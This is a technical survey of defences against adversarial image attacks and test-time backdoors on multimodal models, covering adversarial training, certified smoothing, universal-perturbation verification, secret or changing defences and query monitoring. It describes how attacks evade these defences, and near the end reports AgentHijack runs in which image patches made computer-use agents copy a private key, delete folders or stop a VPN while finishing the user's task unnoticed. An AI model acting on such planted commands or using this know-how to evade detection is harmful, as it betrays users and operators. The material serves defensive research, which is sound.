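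Their tests of targeted attacks used six target sentences, with ten pictures for each. The attack had full access to the hardened weights and computed a separate perturbation for each picture in 5,000 steps.

| Model | Success, changes up to 4/255 | Success, changes up to 16/255 | VQAv2, clean | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 46.1% |
| TeCoA encoder, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 26.7% | 62.9% | 20.4% |
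| FARE encoder, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 65.0% | 67.8% | 27.1% |
| Both stages, second at 4/255 | 0% | 20.0% | 74.1% | 44.5% |
| Both stages, second at 8/255 | 0% | 3.3% | 69.4% | 38.9% |

*Results from Wang, Xie and colleagues. The clean scores for the ordinary model come from its 336-pixel version.*

Hardening stopped every attack within the perturbation limit used in training. Beyond that limit, attacks succeeded against the encoders that took less compute to train, but only 2 of 60 succeeded against the model with the strongest training. Malik and colleagues found much the same when they tested three target sentences on 25 pictures. At a limit of 8, the attack succeeded every time on ordinary LLaVA, 12 per cent of the time with the FARE encoder and never with their largest encoder. Even if the 75 attempts on the largest encoder were independent, zero successes would still be compatible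 with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent.

The training limit seems to matter at the low end too. *AdPO* (2025) reports that encoders trained at 2/255 varied in how well they resisted targeted attacks at 4/255, and that those trained at 4/255 did significantly better.

One of the six target sentences was a command to send an email, and under attack, ordinary LLaVA produced it for every picture. AnyDoor's function call for deleting an account had failed completely on two of three datasets after 500 steps. The email attack ran for ten times as many steps and targeted only one picture at a time, so the result doesn't show which of these differences made it succeed. Still, its success makes it harder to believe that such attacks can't produce commands. After both stages of training, the model never produced the command, even at a perturbation limit of 16.

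An attacker can still influence the most strongly trained model's answers, though not well enough to dictate a sentence. When the attack only had to cause wrong answers, the model's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 69.5 per cent to 61.0 at a limit of 4 and 52.4 at a limit of 8. Wang, Xie and colleagues also noticed that, at a limit of 16, the perturbed pictures seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing. An attacker who had to write the message on the film would be much easier to catch.

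### What the assistant loses

Hardening most harms a model's ability to read text in images. On TextVQA, which tests this ability, the FARE encoder cut LLaVA's score from 46.1 to 27.1 per cent, which would be a serious loss for an assistant that reads medicine labels. Wang, Xie and colleagues' milder model scored 44.5 per cent, almost as high as the original LLaVA. But its encoder is larger than LLaVA's usual one and was trained on different data, so the small gap understates how much hardening lowers the score.

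Bad weather may also be a problem when a camera feeds images to a hardened encoder. Malik and colleagues found that caption scores fell by 57 per cent between the mildest and thickest fog settings with their largest hardened encoder, compared with 14 per cent with the ordinary encoder. The hardened encoder did somewhat better with noise and JPEG compression.

Malik and colleagues ran both encoders side by side to combine their strengths. This raised the caption score on clean pictures from 110 to 126, about the same as ordinary LLaVA's. Under attack at a perturbation limit of 4, the hardened encoder alone scored 93, but the combined model scored only 18 because the attacker exploited the weaker encoder.

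### AnyDoor's budgets are larger

The models above were trained against pixel changes of 2 to 8 out of 255. AnyDoor's whole-image pattern changes pixels by up to 32, and its border can set a pixel to any colour.

There is some reason to hope that training can protect against the whole-image pattern, because a universal perturbation generally has to be larger than one made for a single picture. Mummadi and colleagues trained a street-scene network against single-picture changes of up to 8, and the targeted universal attack needed a limit of 62.5 to succeed. A similar margin would more than cover AnyDoor's limit of 32. But the street-scene attack had to change 95 per cent of the network's pixel labels to match the chosen street, which is probably a good deal harder than making a model output one sentence.

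*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports the closest test on encoders that multimodal models use. It applied universal perturbations to CLIP encoders hardened at 2/255 and measured how often the perturbations caused a wrong label, averaged over eight datasets.

| Universal perturbation | FARE encoder | TeCoA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, changes up to 12/255 | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Whole image, total size kept small but no limit per pixel | 58.3% | 27.0% |
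| Patch of any colour | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The hardened encoders resisted whole-image patterns six times stronger than those used in their training. However, the attacker had computed these patterns on other encoders and would probably do better with gradients from the hardened ones. Hardening was useless against the kind of patch that fooled ordinary encoders 96.0 per cent of the time.

AnyDoor's border is much more like the patch, but it leaves the centre of the picture clear. A patch may cover the object that the encoder has to recognise, so the 96 per cent may not apply to borders. Still, the encoders' training did not prepare them for a strip of pixels in arbitrary colours. A defender could include borders and patches in adversarial training, but *X-Transfer Attacks* notes that training CLIP against several kinds of perturbation at once is unexplored. Until someone does that, trimming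 the edge of each frame may do more against the default border than a week of training, and adversarial training would still be needed for the fainter patterns that trimming can't remove.

None of the evaluations described here tested an adversarially trained model against a test-time backdoor. Lu and colleagues attacked ordinary models, as did Schlarmann and Hein in their main experiments. *X-Transfer Attacks* calls its targeted perturbations a form of test-time backdoor trigger, but they act on every prompt, not only those containing a trigger phrase.

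Schlarmann and Hein's attack would be the natural one to try first, because its limit of 8 out of 255 is within the range that the strongest models were trained for. Malik and colleagues' largest encoder blocked every targeted attack at that limit. This is encouraging, but those attacks had to override what the picture plainly showed. When a user asks which stock to buy, the photograph of a bridge doesn't suggest an answer, so a much smaller shift in the encoder's output might be enough to make the model name GameStop.

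## Guarantees that cover every trigger

The most strongly trained models withstood every targeted attack that researchers tried within the training limit, but a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change a given decision, so it also covers patterns that nobody has computed yet. An attacker whose phrase has become known can optimise a new pattern for as long as they like, but it will fail if it stays within the limit. The proof's value depends on the size of the limit and which decision it covers.

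### A vote among noisy copies

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes randomized smoothing as the certification method that scales best to large models. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. This vote makes a proof possible, as long as the system chooses among a fixed set of answers. Noise can also be used without the vote to clean a picture, but this provides no guarantee.

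Suppose the camera assistant has to answer yes or no to "Is there a knife on the table?", and it says no on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. The noise on each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the copies form a cloud around the original picture. A film on the lens moves the centre of the cloud by the length of its pattern,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

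where $\delta_i$ is the change to colour value $i$. If that length is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Most of the noisy pictures the model now receives could equally have come from the clean scene, and the model has no way to treat them differently.

To turn the overlap into a number, the proof considers all models that output "no" on a share $p$ of the copies and takes the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result, identifies this worst-case model, as Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. The worst-case model outputs "no" on exactly the copies that are most typical of the clean picture compared with the attacked one. Those copies lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$.

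Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is a single bell curve. A boundary with a share $p$ of the curve behind it lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses that. A pattern of length $r$ moves the centre towards the boundary and cuts the share of no answers to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big).$$

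This stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary. The answer therefore can't change for any pattern shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.999 gives about 1.5. The formula does not depend on the trigger, the target response or the attacker's computing power. Nobody can measure $p$ exactly, so the operator counts votes and uses a cautious lower estimate. The certificate then holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9 per cent.

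### From labels to answers

A multimodal model may word its answer differently for every noisy copy, so counting each wording as a separate candidate would make the vote meaningless. Seferis and colleagues describe three ways to sort the outputs into classes first. A robot's commands, such as opening its gripper or moving forward, already form a short list of classes. For content moderation, a second language model labels each answer harmful or harmless. In the general case, the second model compares each new answer with the earlier ones and either adds it to a group with the same meaning or starts a new group. The system returns an answer from the largest group.

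Grouping by meaning suits the camera assistant because the operators don't need to know the target response. Two descriptions of the same laptop would share a group, while a sentence about destroying the world would go into a different one.

The judge makes mistakes, which the proof has to allow for. Let $q$ be the share of answers that the judge puts in the winning class and $p$ the share that really belong there. If there are two classes and the judge errs at the same rate $\epsilon$ in both directions, then

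$$q = p(1-\epsilon) + (1-p)\epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

For $q = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the corrected share is about 0.97. Seferis and colleagues also prove that an operator who knows only that $\epsilon$ is below one half can safely use $q$ as the estimate, as long as $q$ exceeds one half. This seems wiser even for an operator who has measured the judge's error rate, because the corrected share grows with $\epsilon$ and overestimating $\epsilon$ would overstate the radius.

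The assumption of equal error rates matters more. A judge might label a tenth of harmful answers harmless and never make the opposite mistake. If 90 per cent of the answers are harmless, it will label 91 per cent of them harmless, and $q$ is no longer a safe estimate. An attacker who picks the target response can look for one that the judge mislabels, such as a polite recommendation to buy GameStop shares, which doesn't look harmful. The certificate would still hold for the judge's verdict, even if that verdict were wrong.

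Early users of smoothing took tens of thousands of samples per picture, which is hopeless for a model that needs a second or more to write an answer. Seferis and colleagues estimate how much of the radius survives with fewer. On average, $n$ samples give a fraction of about

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the radius that unlimited sampling would give, where $z$ is about 3.3 for the confidence level they used. The estimate assumes that the model answers consistently on most inputs.

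The tests used LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 as the judge and $\sigma = 0.5$. The prompts came from an earlier study in which perturbed pictures made models comply with harmful requests. With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60 per cent of what 1,000 samples gave and half of what 10,000 gave. On four A100 chips, a vote took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 samples, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. An assistant could use 100 samples in ordinary conversation and might reserve 1,000 for questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous.

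One of the four prompts plotted individually got no certificate, because the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy pictures and smoothing can only preserve a good answer the model already gives.

### How far a radius of 1.5 reaches

A radius of 1.5 means little until it is compared with the attacks. Take pictures of 336 by 336 pixels, the size LLaVA-1.5 uses, with colour values from 0 to 1. Each picture has 338,688 values. AnyDoor's whole-image pattern can change each of them by 32/255, or about 0.125, so its length can reach

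$$\sqrt{338{,}688}\times\frac{32}{255} \approx 73.$$

The six-pixel border has only 23,760 values, but each can change by up to 1, the full range, so the total change can have a Euclidean length of up to 154.

| Change to a 336-by-336 picture | Greatest length |
|---|---|
| Certified radius for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.999 | 1.5 |
| Whole image, up to 8/255 per value | 18 |
| Whole image, up to 32/255 per value | 73 |
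| Four corner patches, 32 pixels wide | 111 |
| Border, six pixels wide | 154 |

The change made by the border reaches a length of 154 only if every value flips from one extreme to the other. If the border and the scene behind it had unrelated random colours, the length would be about 63, still about forty times the radius. A change of length 1.5 is too small to shift every value in the picture by even one step on the scale of 255, or to turn a single pixel from black to white.

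The gap comes from the size of the image. The length of a whole-image pattern grows with the square root of the number of pixels, but the radius stays the same. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, the same radius would cover changes of about 7 out of 255 throughout the image, which is close to the limits researchers commonly test.

Taking more samples doesn't help much. If all 10,000 noisy copies gave the same answer, the cautious estimate of $p$ would be 0.9993 and the radius 1.6. Certifying a length of 73 at this noise level would require the same answer from at least $10^{4600}$ copies. The operators could add more noise instead, but with $p = 0.999$ they would need a $\sigma$ of about 24, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, and that much noise would leave nothing of the table to describe.

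The film may still fail against a smoothed model. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of 291 on such a picture, nearly twice the border's maximum, and could well mask the pattern. The proof doesn't include this effect because it covers the worst model that fits the votes, and the real one may be much better. Outside the radius, the operators have no guarantee and must rely on testing the defence against attackers who adapt.

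A certificate can also mislead operators who forget the limit. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of decision, whether or not the decision is right, and that an attacked picture can have one too. Suppose the border makes the assistant give the planted sentence on 99.9 per cent of noisy copies. The operators would calculate a radius of 1.5 for the planted sentence and log it as a certified answer. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing which changes to a picture can't alter the answer, so they recommend giving them only to people with trusted access to the model.

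### The words stay fixed

Seferis and colleagues' method adds noise only to the picture and gives the model the same question with every noisy copy. The certificate compares the model's answers to that question for the patterned picture and the clean one. If the question contains the trigger phrase SUDO, the proof shows that a pattern within the radius can't change the answer. The certificate therefore guarantees a safe answer only if the model already answers safely when given the clean picture and the trigger phrase.

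The trigger phrase in a test-time backdoor has no special meaning to a clean model, so the smoothed model's answer will usually be harmless. But some phrases do harm by themselves, such as a text jailbreak that would work with any picture or none. A smoothed model could give the harmful answer to such a phrase on nearly every copy, and the certificate would protect that answer.

Because each vote keeps the words fixed, every new question also needs a new vote. The operators don't have to list the possible triggers, since each vote uses the question the user has just asked, but they can't certify a picture once when it arrives and rely on that for the rest of the chat. Xu and colleagues mention Open-Vocabulary Certification, which reuses stored results to certify new prompts faster for classifiers like CLIP. Long conversations add another problem, because the fixed text includes the assistant's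 earlier answers, which the picture may have influenced.

Delattre and colleagues extend the proof to changes in the text. They certify LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that reads a picture and a prompt together and labels the pair safe or unsafe. The attacker may add a few tokens to the end of the prompt and perturb the picture, hoping to get an unsafe pair labeled safe. Smoothing adds noise to the picture and randomly replaces tokens in the added text.

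Delattre and colleagues calculate the worst case for changes to the words and the picture together. Two separate certificates wouldn't be enough, because the votes lost to each change can add up, so an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the label. Their test examples were memes in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone but hateful in combination.

On 100 such examples, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could add one token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers the image alone. The joint method certified about three added tokens on average, but it certified almost nothing once the attacker could add five. When the attacker could insert or replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average number of certified tokens fell to a third. The full calculation took about 500 seconds per input on an H100, while a faster version took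 44 seconds and gave smaller radii.

These radii exceed 1.5 largely because the vote follows a different rule. The filter labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046 per cent of noisy copies look unsafe, so an attacker has to suppress almost every unsafe verdict to get through. If $\tau$ is the required share, the formula for the picture alone becomes

$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big),$$

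and the second term contributes about $3.9\sigma$. The likely price is false alarms, since about one unsafe verdict in 22,000 is enough to flag a harmless picture.

The joint certificate is an advance on the fixed-text problem, but it wouldn't stop AnyDoor. The filter checks for unsafe combinations of picture and prompt, and "SUDO, what is on the table?" isn't one. A limit of three extra tokens also gives little assurance against a topic trigger, where the whole question is the trigger. Even if the radius of 3.76 were on the same scale as the worked example, it would be far below 73.

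### Masking pixels instead of adding noise

Border and corner patterns are long because they change a few pixels by a lot. A defence that limits the number of changed pixels, whatever their colours, might work better against them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) built one called SmoothVLM in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*. It makes several copies of the picture, randomly masks some of the pixels in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge model labels which answers contain the attacker's content, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Swapping pixels' colour channels or replacing pixels with random colours also worked, but masking was the most reliable.

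On 300 successful attacks against LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, using ten copies cut the success rate to at most 5 per cent, and between 67.3 and 95.0 per cent of answers recovered the content of the original picture. The attacks used a patch to plant harmful content and had no trigger phrase.

Sun and colleagues call SmoothVLM a certified defence, but its guarantee starts from an assumption about the attack. They define a patch as unstable if masking at least a share $q$ of its pixels makes it fail with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. They also assume that masking the rest of the picture lowers this probability by at most $\mu$. If the defence masks comfortably more than the share $q$, each copy resists the attack with a probability $\alpha$ of at least about $1-\epsilon-\mu$. The chance that the vote of $N$ copies defeats the attack is then

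$$\sum_{k=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.9$, the formula gives 99.99 per cent. But if an attacker computes a new patch that survives masking 60 per cent of the time, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the formula gives 37 per cent. The guarantee depends on the patch being unstable, which Sun and colleagues measured for patches they had made. It therefore doesn't cover every perturbation within a limit, and an attacker who recomputes the patch may still succeed.

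Sun and colleagues tried to break the assumption by averaging over random masks while optimising the patch. After 8,000 steps, or about 50 minutes on an A100, the attack's loss was still above the level needed for success. This is useful evidence, but they call a full attack intractable because it would take at least ten times the usual half hour, and five hours on one chip isn't much for an attacker who needs only one film. They acknowledge that the defence remains vulnerable to whole-image perturbations, which include the faint version of AnyDoor's pattern.

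A proof without the assumption would have to rely on copies with no attacked pixels, because even one could, in the worst case, control the answer. SmoothVLM's tests masked 5 to 20 per cent of pixels, which leaves more than 6,000 of the border's 7,920 pixels in a typical copy. Each copy could keep at most nine pixels, chosen at random from the whole picture, if more than half the copies were to miss the border entirely. Delattre and colleagues describe MMCert, a 2024 method that gives a genuine certificate by keeping random parts of the picture and the prompt, but a version of it certified none of their examples.

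Trimming six pixels from each edge works much better here and gives an exact certificate, because pixels the model never receives can't affect its answer to any question. The proof doesn't require added noise or voting, but it doesn't cover borders wider than six pixels.

### One pattern for every picture

Smoothing covers attackers who can perturb each picture differently, whereas a film on a lens adds the same pattern to every picture. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certificate that takes this shared pattern into account. Suppose an attacker can fool a classifier on one picture only by brightening a certain spot, and on another only by darkening the same spot. A certificate that treats the pictures separately counts both as vulnerable, but a single film can't both brighten and darken the spot, so at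 least one of the pictures is safe.

The method looks for the pattern that leaves the fewest pictures correctly classified:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{j\ne y_i} m_{ij}(\delta) > 0\Big].$$

Here $m_{ij}(\delta)$ is the margin by which the correct label $y_i$ beats label $j$ on picture $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the correct label beats every other. Solving this exactly is infeasible even for small networks. Zeng and colleagues work through the network layer by layer, bounding each curved or bent function with straight lines. This gives a lower bound on each margin, $a_{ij}\cdot\delta + b_{ij}$, in which the same $\delta$ appears for every picture. An optimisation program then finds the worst shared pattern for these bounds. The true accuracy under any pattern within the limit is at least the accuracy the bounds give for that worst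 pattern.

In tests on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 8 out of 255, the shared pattern raised certified accuracy from 52.3 to 63.3 per cent on a small network and from 40.7 to 52.0 per cent on a slightly larger one. The gains on the CIFAR-10 thumbnails were 3 to 4 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues also derive how far a result on sample pictures carries over to new ones, which matters for a camera whose scenes keep changing. For one digit network and changes of up to 6 out of 255, a test on 1,000 samples gave 90 per cent confidence that accuracy on all such digits would stay above 84.7 per cent.

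Later verifiers get tighter bounds. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) also analyzes the pictures jointly, because they share the perturbation. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) adds branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

Operators can also train a network to be easier to certify. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) presents one such method, CITRUS. Certified training, unlike adversarial training, lowers an upper bound on the loss over a whole region of perturbations. In practice, the newer methods bound the loss only within a small box around a perturbation that an attack has found, and a separate verifier checks the finished network.

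CITRUS starts from the fact that a universal pattern has to fool more than one picture. For each batch, the training program works as follows:

1. Find a damaging perturbation for every picture in the batch.
2. Add to each picture the perturbations it found for the others, leaving out the picture's own.
3. Draw a small box around each perturbed picture, bound the loss over the whole box, and adjust the weights to lower that bound.

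Leaving out a picture's own perturbation spares the network from defending against changes that harm only one picture.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial training | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| SABR, certified for single pictures | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| CITRUS with each picture's own perturbation | 50.2% | 40.1% |

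*Results from Xu and Singh on CIFAR-10, for universal changes of up to 8/255.*

CITRUS gained more than ten points of clean accuracy over SABR and lost less than two points of certified accuracy. The 0.9 per cent in the second row is what the verifier could prove for Shafahi and colleagues' method, so the true worst case may be far better. The method did far better against actual attacks in their own tests, on a different network. Much of the protection from such training is therefore unproven, and the evidence for it is that attacks have failed so far. CITRUS's guarantees also came with a large loss of clean accuracy, as the network misclassified more than a third of clean thumbnails. On TinyImageNet, which has more categories, it classified 35.6 per cent of clean pictures correctly, and its certified accuracy was 26.3 per cent for changes of only 1 out of 255.

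All of these networks are tiny compared with a multimodal model. Judging by their layer sizes, Zeng and colleagues' digit networks range from about 90,000 to about two million parameters, and even the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has some 3,500 times as many as the largest of them. For that largest network, certified accuracy was already zero at 8 out of 255, with or without the shared pattern. Zeng and colleagues describe certifying even ImageNet networks as an open problem, and say that very large perturbations, such as patches of any colour, give only trivial results.

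Verification research in 2026 remains at this scale. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the splitting step by working with the difference between two runs of a network on similar inputs. Its method solved more problems than earlier methods in a test set of 817, which covered aircraft collision avoidance, digits, thumbnails and traffic signs.

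Global robustness means that any two similar inputs from a whole region must give similar outputs. The encoder of a multimodal model never receives the question, so a single proof of global robustness for the encoder would cover every scene and every trigger, without a vote for each question. The operators would still need to show that the language model ignores the small shifts that remain in the encoder's output. Nobody has yet proved either part for a model of this size.

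## Secret or changing defences, and limits on what the model may do

Nobody can yet guarantee that the camera assistant will resist every pattern, so its operators should also plan for one that works. They can try to make the attacker's computation obsolete before the resulting pattern does much harm. They can also restrict what the model may do, so that a working pattern achieves little, and make it harder to get a pattern in front of the camera.

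### Making the attacker's work go stale

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) defines a moving-target defence as one that keeps changing a system so that what attackers have learned about it stops being useful. This approach suits defending against a test-time backdoor because the attacker optimises each pattern for particular model weights.

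The benefit depends on how soon the attacker catches up. Suppose the operators change the model every $T$ days. The attacker needs $c$ days to notice, compute a new pattern and deliver it, and in the meantime the old pattern keeps a fraction $\tau$ of its success rate. If $c$ is less than $T$, the attack's average success, relative to an attack on a model that never changes, is

$$1-(1-\tau)\frac{c}{T}.$$

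If the model changes monthly and the attacker catches up in two days, the attacker keeps an average of 93 per cent of the original success rate over the month, even if the old pattern stops working completely. If the attacker needs three weeks to get a new pattern in front of the lens, the average falls to 30 per cent. But if the old pattern keeps half its success rate on the new model, the same three-week delay leaves the average at 65 per cent. Changing the model therefore helps mainly where delivery is slow and patterns transfer poorly.

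### Secret transformations

Operators can also keep part of the model's input processing secret. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) does this by shuffling pixels:

1. The operator draws a secret key, which is a fixed reordering of the pixels in a small block.
2. The operator trains the model on pictures with every block shuffled in that order.
3. In use, the system shuffles each new picture the same way before the model receives it.

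An attacker without the key computes gradients for the wrong arrangement of pixels, and the shuffling then scrambles the resulting pattern. A block of $n$ pixels has $n!$ possible keys, or about $2\times10^{13}$ for 16 pixels.

That number overstates the protection, because *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) notes that a key close to the right one may be enough. It tests only attackers who lack the real key and instead guess one, average gradients over 30 keys, or train a substitute model with a key of their own. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) says the defence works as long as the key stays secret. An insider who can copy the weights can probably copy the key too. Replacing a leaked key means retraining the model, because it has learned to read images shuffled in one particular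 order. Researchers designed these defences for classifiers, and an assistant that has to read small print might lose more accuracy.

### Random transformations

Drawing a new random transformation for every picture avoids the problem of a leaked key. The best-known version, BaRT, applies a long random series of changes such as blurring, noise and compression. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that BaRT's original evaluation used a weak attack, which estimated gradients with networks trained to imitate each transformation. The paper's copy of BaRT classified 52.3 per cent of pictures correctly against that attack, but only 25.2 per cent when the attack used exact gradients wherever these existed.

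They then tuned the strongest random defence they could and attacked it. The usual attack, which averages gradients over random draws, left its accuracy at 70.8 per cent, but their improved attack cut it to 6.3 per cent. *DRIFT* (2025) also reports that BaRT and JPEG compression collapse under adaptive attack, while its own filter-based defence kept more than 50 per cent accuracy on two of the classifiers it tested.

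The newest evidence on a multimodal model is more favourable. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, added random noise to pictures before LLaVA received them. Even when the attacker averaged over the noise, LLaVA's performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of adversarially trained models. The noise appears to move an attacked picture's vectors closer to those of the clean picture, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. However, they say the gain does not extend to attackers with full knowledge who adapt completely. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claims for random augmentation in the same way.

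A defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fail against another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had tried to use adaptive attacks. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so testers have to design an attack for each defence.

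Fresh randomness also helps a malicious user who keeps repeating a request. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. A defence that resists 90 per cent of independent tries has only a 12 per cent chance of resisting 20 in a row.

Lucas and colleagues' remedy is to use the same noise every time. DiffPure, the diffusion-based cleaner, kept 67 per cent accuracy under attack with one fixed noise pattern, 83 per cent when it alternated between two, and 88 per cent with fresh noise. Most of its protection therefore comes from removing the noise, not from the randomness. The camera assistant could draw a new secret noise pattern each morning and use it all day. A malicious user would then gain less by repeating the question, although each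 new frame of a live scene differs slightly, which gives them another chance.

### Choosing among several models

A system can pick one of several models at random for each question. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this defence weak when attackers know the models and there are only three to six, since one perturbation might mislead them all. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports breaking an existing defence of this kind with a better adaptive attack. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) has since worked out when such ensembles can still help.

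An attack on computer-using agents gives some idea of how much harder an attacker's task becomes when the defender may use any of several known models, or one the attacker doesn't know. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, optimised image patches that make an agent write a harmful program when the patch appears in a screenshot. A desktop-background patch for one model took about 20,000 optimisation steps. A patch for three models took about 74,000 steps and worked at least 92 per cent of the time on each, but it failed on a fourth model from the same Llama 3.2 family that was not used in the optimisation.

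Suppose a pattern works on only one of five models. If the system picks a model at random for every question, the attacker has a 67 per cent chance of at least one success in five tries. Assigning one model to each camera for a week would be better, because repeating the question wouldn't reach a different model.

The 2019 visual-sensing paper proposes a stronger version: each device generates its own new models and runs several together, so disagreement among them can also expose an attack. These models are small image networks, and generating a new multimodal model for each camera would take far more computation.

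### Replacing the image encoder

Replacing only the encoder takes less compute. LLaVA-1.5 took about a day to train, so an operator could fit a similar model with a new encoder every month. The new encoder has to be substantially different from the old one, since perturbed images often still work after a model is fine-tuned. It should also not be a popular public encoder, because *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* points out that an attacker can prepare an image on an open model and use it against any system with the same encoder.

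An attack can succeed even when the attacker doesn't know the model's encoder. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, computed perturbations on five open encoders and tested them on closed models. With pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, GPT-6.1 Sol described the attacker's target picture in 36.8 per cent of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 50.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 72.1 per cent.

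They also trained a small network, SPARK, to produce a good starting perturbation for any pair of pictures. In a test on six open models, attacks starting from SPARK's output succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time after 50 steps, compared with 61.6 per cent after 300 steps from a random start. A faster attack shortens the time between an encoder change and the next working pattern. Halving the pixel limit to 8 still hindered the attack, reducing success from a random start to 22.5 per cent.

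These attacks change what a model reports seeing, whatever the user asks. The attack by Aichberger and colleagues works only if the model writes an exact program, and their patch didn't transfer at all. Replacing the encoder may therefore protect better against planted commands than against misleading descriptions. Its protection against advice tied to a topic is probably in between, but nobody has measured it.

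### Watching for attackers who ask questions

An attacker who can't copy the model may try to learn about it through queries. Such attacks send long series of nearly identical pictures, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a defence in which the service stores a summary of each query and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to earlier ones.

Attackers with several accounts can spread their queries across them. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries, which left it vulnerable to this tactic. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) explains that Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts because fake accounts are easy to create. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*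 (2023), Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading query attacks, sometimes to zero.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes adaptive attacks that evade this defence by adjusting the direction and size of each change so that successive queries stay just below the similarity threshold. Innocent queries can also look alike and cause false alarms. In response, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* proposes also checking the model's answers for patterns over time, which an attacker can't disguise just by varying the pictures.

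A monitor can't detect an attacker who works on a private copy of the model, as in AnyDoor. Of the 65 studies Jain and colleagues count, 36 assume no access to the model's internals and 16 assume full access. The 36 include attacks through surrogate models, which need few or no queries to the target. Monitoring is therefore most useful alongside a secret model, because attackers would have to query the monitored service to learn the secret. It wouldn't help if the attacker could buy the same device and query it at home.

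### What hijacked agents did

*AgentHijack* shows what an image can make a model do when the model controls a computer. The researchers gave agents harmless tasks that involved visiting web pages containing the optimised patches. The planted commands included copying a private login key, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service. The researchers tested five models, with 120 runs each.

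| Model | Wrote the command | Agent software accepted it | Computer changed as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 runs | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the file and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checked only whether the job was done would not have noticed that the agent had copied the file.

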